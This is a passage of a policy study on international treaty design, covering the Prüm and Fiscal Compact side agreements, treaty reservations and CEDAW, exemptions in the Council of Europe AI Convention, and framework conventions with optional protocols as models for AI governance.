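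Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, objected more broadly. Thierry Balzacq argued that Prüm breached EU members' duty to cooperate loyally, because the seven signatories had bypassed a wider plan for sharing police information that the Commission was preparing. He also thought such side agreements damaged trust between members. Elspeth Guild told the House of Lords European Union Committee that turning privately negotiated treaties into EU law looked "underhanded and dishonest". The committee concluded that the seven had certainly breached the spirit of the duty to cooperate loyally and might have breached its letter.

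Germany declined to give the inquiry more than one written answer, but its ministers made their case elsewhere. Wolfgang Schäuble, by then interior minister, said that the seven had expected EU procedures to take too long. In the German presidency's statement, *Politie mag databanken in hele EU raadplegen*, he argued that the treaty should benefit all 27 members and that its first results proved its worth. Checking unsolved German cases against Austria's database had produced about 1,500 matches in six weeks. The presidency also said that the treaty already contained careful data protection rules, so the EU could absorb it without waiting for a general EU law on data protection.

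The numbers are less persuasive than they look. Tony Bunyan, Statewatch's director, told the inquiry that the first search had cleared a backlog of old cases and that later searches would find far fewer matches. The House of Lords European Union Committee agreed, and added that the Commission's wider plan might have done as well or better. That is possible, but the Prüm system was already running while the Commission's plan was still a draft.

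Britain's own conduct is a better defence of the founders. The seven had invited Britain to the negotiations, but it stayed away because it disliked some of the draft. This "perplexed" the committee, because a government can negotiate without having to sign. Once the text came before the Council, Britain got the emergency border-crossing clause removed simply by objecting. Absorption required unanimity, so no government could be forced to accept Prüm.

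That answers the complaint better for governments than for parliaments and citizens, who were not offered a seat in 2005. It also doesn't answer the complaint for countries that joined the EU later and had to accept the rules as a condition of entry. Their peoples consented to the rules, but only as part of a much larger bargain that they could hardly turn down.

### The Fiscal Compact, a pact that stayed outside

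Not every side agreement ends up in EU law. In December 2011, during the debt crisis, Britain blocked a treaty change meant to tighten budget discipline. The following March, all 27 members except Britain and the Czech Republic signed a separate treaty, commonly called the Fiscal Compact. Euro countries had to write a limit on their structural deficit into national law, usually 0.5 per cent of national income. The structural deficit is the deficit that would remain if the economy were neither booming nor in recession.

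The Fiscal Compact's signatories promised to take steps to bring its substance into EU law within five years of its entry into force in January 2013. The Commission proposed a law to do so in December 2017, but the Council never adopted it. When the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024, it took up some of the compact's aims but did not copy its deficit limit, and the compact remains a separate treaty.

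| | Schengen | Prüm | Fiscal Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| Main benefit reserved for members | Travel without border checks | Access to police databases | For euro countries, access to rescue loans |
| Absorption planned in the original text | No | Yes, proposal within three years of entry into force | Yes, steps within five years of entry into force |
| Time from signing to EU law | 14 years | 3 years | Largely not absorbed |

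Whether an agreement is absorbed into EU law evidently depends less on a promise to absorb it than on what the agreement does. Schengen and Prüm gave members a service that improved as others joined. The Fiscal Compact mainly restricted its members' budgets, and a government outside it had more freedom to borrow. The link to rescue loans gave euro countries a strong reason to ratify the compact, but no reason to move it into EU law once they had.

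Schengen and Prüm also needed constant joint management to update the databases, agree on visa rules and settle disputes, and the EU's institutions were well suited to that work. A deficit limit in a national constitution can operate without those institutions. Much of the compact also overlapped with existing EU budget rules, and by 2017 the crisis that had made governments willing to sign it was over.

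### AI agreements that could spread this way

In the imaginary AI agreement, commitment (b), on testing and security, is the most promising place to start. A few governments could agree to accept one another's safety tests, so that a developer could test a model once and sell it in all their countries. Developers elsewhere would have to repeat the tests for each market, which would soon give their governments a reason to ask to join.

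Labels for AI-made content, under (c), could work even more like Prüm. Many labels consist of a hidden signal that only the developer's own software can read reliably. A police force or newspaper in one country could send a suspicious video to the other members' contact points, which would run it through the detectors of developers based in their countries. The contact points would answer "hit" or "no hit", and obtaining details about the user would require a separate legal request. The search would become more useful as more developers joined, although a missing label would not prove that a video was genuine.

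The same method works less well for warnings about dangerous flaws. A testing institute that asks whether others have found a particular way around a model's safeguards reveals the technique by asking. Members would have to trust one another's security before they could run such a system, which is another reason to begin with a small group.

A ban on live facial recognition, under (d), looks more like the Fiscal Compact, since a state that uses it would lose little by staying outside. A small group could begin an agreement on nuclear launches, under (a), only if it included states with nuclear weapons.

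### The network of AI safety institutes

The nearest existing candidate is a network of government bodies that test advanced AI. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. It then had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, and rivalry between blocs limits how far any such group can expand.

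The network has mostly produced shared methods. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. Later exercises covered testing in several languages and the testing of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This is useful groundwork, since no country should accept another's test certificate until both know that their laboratories would reach similar results.

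The network has a small group of members, as Schengen and Prüm did at first, but only the beginnings of a working system. No treaty requires its members to test a model, share a finding or accept a foreign result, and many of the institutes depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. A country outside the network loses some expertise and influence, but its developers can still sell their models in member countries, and its government can read whatever the members publish.

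The members also agree less on aims than the Prüm seven did. In 2025, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own. The network's new title emphasizes measurement, which allows governments to work together on how to test a model while disagreeing about which results should keep it off the market. To accept one another's certificates, they would have to settle at least part of that disagreement.

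The network also has no larger body to absorb its rules, as the EU absorbed those of Schengen and Prüm. The EU could come closest to filling that role by writing the network's test methods into its requirements under the AI Act, which would make the methods binding on companies that sell advanced models in Europe. Other governments might copy those requirements, much as later members adopted Schengen's rules.

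The complaints about Prüm would then apply to testing, especially in countries like the poor state that had no part in writing the methods. The network could reduce this problem now, while its methods are still voluntary, by publishing drafts with cost estimates and inviting non-members to comment. Members' parliaments could also ask to see the drafts before any government proposes to make them law. Countries that expect to join later should accept the invitation to comment even if they dislike the draft, since Britain gained nothing by staying away from the talks on Prüm.

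## Reservations, declarations and exemptions in AI treaties

Denmark needed eleven other governments to agree to its opt-outs from the Maastricht Treaty. Under many treaties outside the EU, a state can exempt itself by making a reservation, a statement on joining that excludes or changes the effect of a provision on that state. The Council of Europe's AI Convention allows only one kind of reservation, but its parties still have a good deal of freedom because the negotiators wrote exemptions into the text.

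### The "object and purpose" test

The League of Nations, and at first the United Nations, let a state join a treaty with a reservation only if every existing party accepted the reservation. The Genocide Convention of 1948 had no clause on reservations, and the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to join without letting the International Court of Justice decide disputes about it. Several governments objected, so the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether a state could keep a contested reservation and still be a party.

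In 1951 the International Court of Justice held, by seven votes to five, that a state could join the Genocide Convention despite objections to its reservation if the reservation was compatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". The Court reasoned that the states adopting the treaty wanted as many members as possible, so an objection to a minor reservation should not keep a state out. But they could not have meant to sacrifice the treaty's aim to "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible". Each party would judge compatibility for itself. Four of the dissenting judges thought this test too subjective to work. They also thought it more important that all parties have the same obligations than that every state join.

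The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties later turned the Court's approach into general rules:

- **Article 19.** A state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty allows only certain other reservations, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.
- **Article 20.** A reservation that the treaty expressly allows normally needs nobody's acceptance. For most others, each party accepts or objects for itself, and twelve months of silence normally count as acceptance.
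- **Article 21.** A reservation changes the obligations between the reserving state and each state that accepts it, in both directions. The other parties' obligations to one another stay the same.
- **Article 22.** A state may withdraw a reservation or an objection at any time, unless the treaty provides otherwise.
- **Article 23.** Reservations and objections must be in writing. A state that makes a reservation when it signs must confirm it when it ratifies.

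### What an objection does

An objection to a reservation has much less effect than a veto. Unless the objecting state clearly says otherwise, the treaty still applies between it and the reserving state, except for the parts of provisions that the reservation excludes or changes. If the reservation simply excludes a provision, objecting to the reservation has the same result as accepting it.

Suppose the imaginary AI agreement permitted reservations and the camera state made one against (d), the ban on live facial recognition by police. If a neighbour objected, (d) would still not apply between the two states, which is what the camera state wanted. The neighbour could refuse all treaty relations with the camera state, but it would then lose the benefit of that state's promise on nuclear launches. Retaliation would not help either. A government can answer a reservation about tariffs by raising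 its own tariffs, but it gains nothing by letting its police use live facial recognition on its own citizens.

Some courts have held a state to a whole treaty provision after finding its reservation invalid, as the European Court of Human Rights did to Switzerland in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission adopted a milder version, which presumes that a state must comply without its invalid reservation unless it has shown that it would not have joined on those terms. Both approaches require someone to decide that the reservation is invalid, and most treaties have no court that can do so.

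### The women's rights convention

The UN adopted the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) in 1979. By 2024 it had 189 parties, nearly every country. The United States has signed but never ratified it. Article 28 bans reservations that are incompatible with the convention's object and purpose.

Many reservations to CEDAW, the UN convention on discrimination against women, concern Article 2, which requires states to end discrimination in their laws and policies, or Article 16, on equality in marriage and the family. The expert committee that monitors the treaty regards both articles as central. In 1990, when CEDAW had a little over 100 parties, the legal scholar Rebecca Cook counted 88 substantive reservations from at least 23 of them. Some reservations have no clear limit. When Saudi Arabia joined in 2000, it declared that it had no duty to observe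 any term that conflicted with Islamic law, without listing those terms. About a dozen European governments objected, but Saudi Arabia became a party with its reservation in place.

Defenders of this leniency reply that a state that joins the treaty has to report to the committee, which asks about its reservations each time, and that women's groups can cite the treaty against their government. Several states later withdrew reservations. Kuwait joined in 1994 with a reservation against women's equal right to vote and withdrew it in 2005. Morocco withdrew its reservations on marriage and on children's nationality in 2011, and Tunisia withdrew most of its reservations in 2014. All three might have stayed out of the treaty if it had banned reservations.

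It is hard to tell how much CEDAW contributed to these changes. Kuwait's parliament, for example, gave women the vote months before the government withdrew the reservation. Reservations can be temporary, but many of those to Article 16 have lasted for decades, so the record gives little reason to expect states to withdraw their reservations.

### One permitted reservation

CEDAW's reservations are easy to find because each state had to write its own. The AI Convention is harder to assess this way. Article 34 permits only the reservation described in Article 33, the "federal clause", which lets a federal state adapt its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its regions. The central government is still bound by the Convention and must recommend it to the regions. The clause exists because some central governments lack the constitutional power to impose such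 rules on their regions, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024).

The United States, Canada and Switzerland, all federations, have signed. Most American police officers work for states, counties or cities, so if the United States ratified with this reservation, much of the country's police use of AI might be subject only to encouragement from the federal government.

Since the treaty names the only reservation it allows, Article 19 of the Vienna Convention rules out all others, and nobody has to argue about object and purpose. By that measure the AI Convention is far stricter than CEDAW. But other clauses give its parties much of the freedom that they might have sought through reservations:

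| Clause | Subject | Effect | Must parties report on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1)(b) | Private companies | Each party chooses how to deal with them | Yes |
| Article 3(2) | National security | Each party may leave these activities out | No |
| Article 3(3) | Research and development | Mostly outside the treaty until a system is available for use | No |
| Article 3(4) | National defence | Outside the treaty for everyone | No |
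| Article 27(2) | EU law | EU members apply EU rules among themselves | No separate duty |

The Convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts". It must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe, these measures need not include new laws and can be voluntary. One party could therefore regulate companies by statute while another relied on an industry code.

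A party may change its declaration at any time, whereas a state normally has to make a reservation when it joins and can later only narrow or withdraw it. The drafters expected parties that begin with other measures to do more as their regulation develops, but Article 3 does not stop a party from later doing less. The Dutch Treaty Database mistakenly files these declarations under "reservation". The treaty offers the choice, so a party that makes it has not excluded any part of the treaty, and the others have no reservation to object to.

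The national security clause has limits. The Council of Europe explains that the Convention still covers ordinary police work and security systems that a government uses for other purposes. Exempt activities must also comply with human rights law. But a government doesn't have to declare that it is using the exemption. It doesn't have to report on it either, as Ævarsdóttir (2024) points out in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which examined the draft for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. If a government treated face scanning at a demonstration as a matter of national security, the other parties might never find out.

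Article 27(2) has the narrower purpose of sparing EU members from applying two sets of rules to one another. It also covers non-members such as Norway, as far as EU rules bind them. EU members must still apply the Convention in full toward all other parties, regardless of the opt-outs Denmark and Ireland have within EU law.

The Convention leaves out much of what the imaginary agreement's six commitments cover. It could not contain (a), on nuclear launches, because defence is outside its scope. It does little for (b), because the tests would take place before a model's release, when the Convention mostly does not apply. On (d), Article 16 requires each party only to assess whether certain uses of AI need a ban. On (e), Article 18 requires parties to take account of children's vulnerability but does not mention chatbots. The closest match is (c), because Article 8 requires measures on identifying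 AI-made content. However, most of that content comes from private companies' tools, so even this duty depends heavily on each party's declaration.

### Two exemptions, two sponsors

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs the negotiations from documents and seven interviews. The United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, dominated the talks.

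The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and to let states opt out. The United States wanted to leave companies out unless a state chose to include them, and Canada, Japan and the UK supported this position. The Biden administration could set rules for federal agencies and their contractors, but Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI companies. American negotiators would therefore accept binding duties only for public uses of AI.

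The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to prevent governments that disrespect human rights, China's in particular, from joining without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments consider national security their own responsibility and insisted on excluding it from the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the United States eventually gave way.

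Each side thus protected the subject on which it had least room to negotiate, and the treaty ended up with both gaps. Its two strongest supporters each weakened a different part of it, whereas Guzman's consent problem usually brings to mind a few reluctant states holding back a willing majority.

Many EU members, including Germany and France, also cared more about wide membership than about a demanding text. The AI Act would bind their companies whatever the Convention required, so the weaker wording did little to reduce their own citizens' protection.

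When proposing ratification, the European Commission (2025) said that parties have to address the AI risks from companies but can choose whether to apply the Convention's obligations or take other measures. Hoxtell describes this very wide choice of means as a victory for the American "opt-in" model, while Ævarsdóttir calls it "à la carte". Both descriptions are a little too strong, because no party may ignore companies altogether.

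### Objections from parliamentarians and campaigners

PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), an opinion approved unanimously that April, called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole". Private firms develop and run many AI systems, and European human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private parties. PACE asked all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty's principles fully to companies when making their declarations, but did not try to reopen the compromise.

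PACE proposed letting a party restrict the Convention where this was "necessary" to protect national security or defence, and deleting the separate exclusion of defence. The treaty would then have applied by default, and a government would have had to justify each restriction. Ministers adopted the Convention a month later with neither change. Human rights law still requires security measures to be necessary and proportionate, but the Convention adds no supervision of its own.

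Civil society groups made similar complaints. CAIDP, which campaigns on AI policy, regretted that the text did not fully cover the private systems with the greatest impact, and ECNL, representing a conference of international NGOs, opposed the blanket exemptions. Ævarsdóttir also reports that Amnesty International asked for a clear ban on public facial recognition, and that the European Data Protection Supervisor expected countries to apply the treaty differently because its wording was so general.

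The critics also objected to how the governments had reached the compromise. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry could attend the full meetings, but only potential parties could join the group that drafted the text. A draft from December 2023 still included an option that covered both public bodies and companies. The drafting group settled on the final wording shortly before the last full meeting, too late for a proper debate. The secrecy resembles that of the Prüm negotiations, although outsiders did see several drafts of this treaty.

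Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the level of protection fell during the drafting. But she argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, because the treaty requires consistency with human rights law and courts can use the treaty's principles to develop that law. This argument is stronger for Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights can develop the law in this way, than for signatories such as Japan or the United States, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

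### Norway, Ukraine and the EU

By the summer of 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database showed three declarations about companies:

| Party | Date | Private companies | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | Will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them | No statement |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | Will take "other appropriate measures" | Excludes areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control |
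| EU | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | Will apply the treaty's principles and obligations through the AI Act | Wherever the EU treaties apply |

Ukraine, a Council of Europe member, chose the course that PACE had urged members to avoid. Its declaration shows other governments which of the two options Ukraine has picked, but it names no measures, so they cannot learn from it what Ukrainian companies will have to do. Ukraine may have a good reason for this. It is at war and is a candidate for EU membership, so it may not want to design its own rules for companies when it expects to adopt the EU's. It could amend its declaration after adopting them.

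The EU's declaration is much more informative, since anyone can read the AI Act and regulators can enforce it. But in the declaration, the EU mostly promises the other parties what its law already required. The Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, while the Convention's principles have no such categories, so the two may not match everywhere. If the EU later weakened the Act, people's protection could decline without any change to the declaration's wording.

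The other 18 signatories have not said what they will do about companies, and they need not do so until they ratify. Within two years of ratifying, each must report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member governments, on how it is dealing with both public bodies and companies. Ævarsdóttir hopes that these reports and pressure from other governments will gradually raise standards. The Conference's recommendations will not be binding, and governments are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

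### Not yet in force

The Convention did not enter into force in 2025, contrary to claims on some websites. No state had ratified it when Stoyanova wrote her article that year. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first ratification, by the EU, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova on 15 May 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The signatories are the EU, 15 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, none of which has signed separately.

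The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. Four more parties must ratify, and a waiting period of just over three months follows. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the Convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

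After that, other countries may join, but less freely than the treaty's global ambitions suggest. Under Article 31, a state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the negotiations needs an invitation, and every existing party must consent to it. One government could therefore keep a newcomer out, as happened when Bulgaria and Romania sought to join Schengen.

Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. If that is right, the concession on companies helped obtain a signature from the United States but no binding commitment. Everyone else can still use the concession, as Ukraine's declaration shows.

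Another design would have avoided this. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted a treaty that covered companies by default and let a state exclude them by declaration, under strict conditions. Only the states that used the opt-out would have had weaker duties, and nothing would have been lost if the United States had failed to ratify. Campaigners similarly told the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in a letter to seek an exception for his own country rather than "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards".

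The United States had a political reason to prefer the final version, which spared it from openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. The embarrassment of an open exemption makes negotiations harder, but it is also useful. If (e), on companion chatbots for children, applied to everyone by default in the imaginary agreement, the chatbot state would have to refuse in writing, and parents and opposition parties there could ask why. The treaty could also let the state narrow its exemption at any time but never widen it. Article 3(1)(b) has no such limit.

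## Framework conventions with optional protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Governments that disagree about a commitment can keep it out of the convention and put it in a protocol that only some of them join. A state that dislikes a protocol needs no reservation or exemption, because the protocol does not bind it until it joins.

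### What each step settles

First, governments agree on an aim, some general duties and a way to keep negotiating. In *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, adopted in 1985, they promised to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that harm the ozone layer. The text banned no chemicals and set no limits, but it created a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties. The conference can adopt a protocol if the secretariat has sent out the draft at least six months earlier.

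A protocol then sets out who must do what, and by when. Only states that have joined the convention can join its protocols, and only a protocol's parties vote on how to run it.

A protocol adds a new text beside an existing one, and willing states can start applying it while the others stay out. An amendment changes the existing text and usually can't take effect until a large share of the parties, sometimes all of them, have accepted it. In December 2012, for example, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases agreed on an amendment with new targets for 2013 to 2020. It needed acceptance from three-quarters of them and took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the target period ended.

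The ozone treaties also have a faster tool, the adjustment, which tightens limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers:

| Tool | Example | How governments agree | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Vienna, 1985 | Each state ratifies | States that join |
| Protocol | Montreal, 1987 | Each state ratifies | Convention members that join |
| Amendment | Kigali, 2016, which added new gases | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails, then each state ratifies | States that ratify |
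| Adjustment | Earlier end dates for chemicals already covered | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails, with majorities of both richer and developing countries | Every party to the protocol |

An adjustment can bind a state to a limit it voted against. The state accepted that possibility when it joined the protocol, and in practice the parties have decided by consensus.

### Ozone: a protocol that every country joined

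Two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989. At first, it required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Later changes required an almost complete phase-out and added many other substances.

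The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person ten extra years to comply. In 1990, governments added a fund through which richer members paid for the switch to substitutes. China and India joined only after that, so the extra time alone was apparently not enough for them.

Members also had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and later stop selling to them. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it met the same limits. Joining remained legally voluntary, but a country that stayed out without meeting the limits lost its suppliers and customers among the members.

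Every country eventually joined, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). That September, the World Meteorological Organization reported that the 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992. The organization's head expected the ozone layer to recover fully within decades, according to Wang's *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

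An old exemption now threatens part of that progress. The protocol's limits do not cover feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, and more of these chemicals escape into the air than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites research suggesting that feedstocks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that scientists are losing the means to track that recovery.

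Ozone depletion was an easier problem than AI because a small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell. A government that wants the most capable AI model for its army or economy has no substitute available.

### Climate: targets for some, then pledges from all

The 1992 climate convention also began with general duties, which nearly every country accepted. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol then set emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, so Kyoto differs from Gilligan's model of tailored limits, in which every state must cut its emissions by some amount.

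That omission kept the United States, the largest potential member at the time, out of the protocol. Months before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the country without also setting new commitments for developing countries. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. The remaining countries with targets met them as a group, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after 1990, but global emissions kept rising.

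The Paris Agreement of 2015 reversed the arrangement. Every party has to submit a pledge every five years, and each pledge should go further than the last, but governments choose the content themselves. The agreement took effect in under a year, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but in late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if governments carried out their pledges in full.

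Even undemanding terms did not prevent withdrawal. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026, and its government announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention.

In the imaginary AI agreement, self-set pledges would suit (f), the research fund, much better than (b), on testing and security. Under (b), a government could pledge to test only the models its companies had already tested.

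### Weapons: at least two protocols each

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) puts almost all its rules about weapons in separate protocols. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can accept others at any time. The three original protocols covered mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Governments added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and rules on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

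The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is an à la carte treaty, but states must accept at least two of its five protocols, which rules out only six of the 32 possible combinations. In March 2025, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties to the convention, of which 121 had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments, 111 the one on lasers and 99 the one on unexploded munitions.

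Requiring states to accept a minimum number of protocols does not guarantee that they give up anything they want. Armies had little use for undetectable fragments, which probably helps explain why the protocol banning them has the most members. But states can also accept more protocols later. The United States joined in 1995 with two and accepted three more in 2009.

Under the convention, if two of three states at war have accepted a protocol and the third has not, the two must still obey it toward each other. A state can leave the convention or a single protocol with a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

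### The talks on autonomous weapons

Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014. In 2023, they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group agreed on a set of elements, according to a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of that year.

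The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war were sufficient. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that Israel was also opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

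At the end of the talks, the experts received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. One diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

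A protocol on autonomous weapons would need only twenty states to take effect, and no government would have to join it. But CCW members decide by consensus, so any single country can stop an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. Making the protocol optional therefore does little to solve the consent problem, because a member that doesn't want to join can still prevent the others from having one.

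Russia and the United States might block a treaty they could ignore because a finished protocol would probably still cause them trouble. Allies might refuse to take part in operations that used banned weapons, and other governments could cite the text against them.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW. Dissatisfied CCW members did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many countries joined the resulting bans, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. According to Farge, some observers and former military officers now want states to consider this route for autonomous weapons. A willing majority would get its treaty, but the countries that build most of these weapons would be outside it, which is the best argument for continuing the Geneva talks for two more years.

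### Abolishing the death penalty

An optional protocol can also add a moral commitment to a widely accepted treaty. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has more than 170 parties. Article 6 protects the right to life but lets countries that still have the death penalty use it for "the most serious crimes". Requiring abolition in the covenant itself would have kept many states from joining.

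The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights leaves abolition of the death penalty to an optional protocol. The UN General Assembly adopted this second optional protocol in December 1989 by 59 votes to 26, with 48 abstentions. Its parties may not execute anyone and must abolish the death penalty. The only reservation they may make is for the most serious military crimes in wartime, and they must make it when they join. About ninety states are parties. The United States and Japan have joined the covenant but not the protocol, and both still carry out executions.

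The 26 opponents could not block the text by voting against it. If the Assembly had required consensus, as the CCW does, there would be no protocol.

Most members had abolished the death penalty before they joined, so membership figures are weak evidence that the protocol changed anyone's policy. The protocol is more useful for preventing countries from reinstating the death penalty. Its drafters deliberately left out a withdrawal clause, and the UN's Human Rights Committee concludes that no party can leave. The Philippines joined in 2007, and its lower house voted in 2017 to bring executions back. Opponents cited the protocol, but it was only one of several reasons the bill stalled in the Senate.

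This model partly answers the objection that universal values cannot be optional. Governments that regard execution as a violation of human rights did not have to agree that it was acceptable elsewhere. They set out their position in a protocol and invited others to join, while every country in the covenant remained bound by its limits on executions in the meantime. However, prisoners in countries that stay out of the protocol do not get its protection.

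### Protocols to the AI Convention

The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI Convention allows for "further instruments to address specific issues". An amendment would be a poor way to add them. Under Article 28, it takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so each new party adds another government that can delay it.

Separate protocols would avoid this. The Council of Europe has long experience with them. A 1983 protocol to its human rights convention abolished the death penalty in peacetime, and a 2002 protocol extended the abolition to wartime. The AI Convention's preamble, however, sets no timetable for protocols and names no subjects for them.

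Private companies are an obvious first subject for a protocol. By joining it, Norway and the EU could turn their changeable declarations about companies into a lasting obligation without asking Ukraine or the United States to do the same. Members could write another protocol on security services, which the convention lets them exclude, but far fewer governments would probably join it.

### Proposals for a worldwide AI framework

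In 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues. The paper proposes a worldwide treaty with supporting protocols. It identifies three tasks for governments: realising AI's global benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate choices about what AI should mean for humanity's future.

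Optional protocols suit the task of widening access to AI, because one group of countries could pay for access in poorer ones without waiting for everybody. Choices about humanity's future are harder to handle this way. If ten states agreed on how far companies may go in building systems more capable than people, countries that hadn't joined would also live with the result.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a book chapter on framework conventions for AI, observes that few proposals for governing AI have dealt with treaty design at all. Later schemes have differed mainly in how much they put in the first text:

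- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends starting with firm duties. Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power would face audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could order them to pause.
- Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, would start with a "level zero" that covers only catastrophic risk and does not mention human rights. It would include oversight of the most advanced AI, basic safety requirements and a crisis response. Optional protocols on other goals would come later.
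- NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests six separate results for the UN's talks on AI over several years, among them a framework for evaluating advanced models and a declaration on reliable information. These would not need a treaty.

Bayer's scheme is the closest to a core with options, and leaving out human rights might help bring in China. But a core limited to catastrophe would still affect countries unequally. Oversight of advanced AI would apply to a handful of companies in two or three countries, whose governments may find it harder to accept than a privacy clause. Bayer also expects governments to compromise more easily because the danger seems distant. That argument weakens as AI improves and the danger seems closer, although governments would then have more reason to act.

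### Whether AI leaves enough time

The main objection to a framework is that it lets governments sign something now and postpone the difficult part. The Kyoto Protocol was adopted more than five years after the climate convention and entered into force nearly thirteen years after it. The autonomous weapons talks will have lasted fourteen years by the end of 2028. AI developers release new models every few months, so a protocol on testing could describe systems that nobody uses any more. Brazil's ambassador said in Geneva that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," ABC News reported. A framework may also do some harm by making voters think their governments have dealt with the problem.

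Supporters of framework conventions can point to ozone, where the first protocol followed the convention by thirty months. They can also argue that governments can adopt a convention and its protocols together. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened for signature with three protocols attached, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights was adopted with an optional protocol on individual complaints. Once a protocol exists, its parties can adjust its technical limits to keep them current without another round of ratification.

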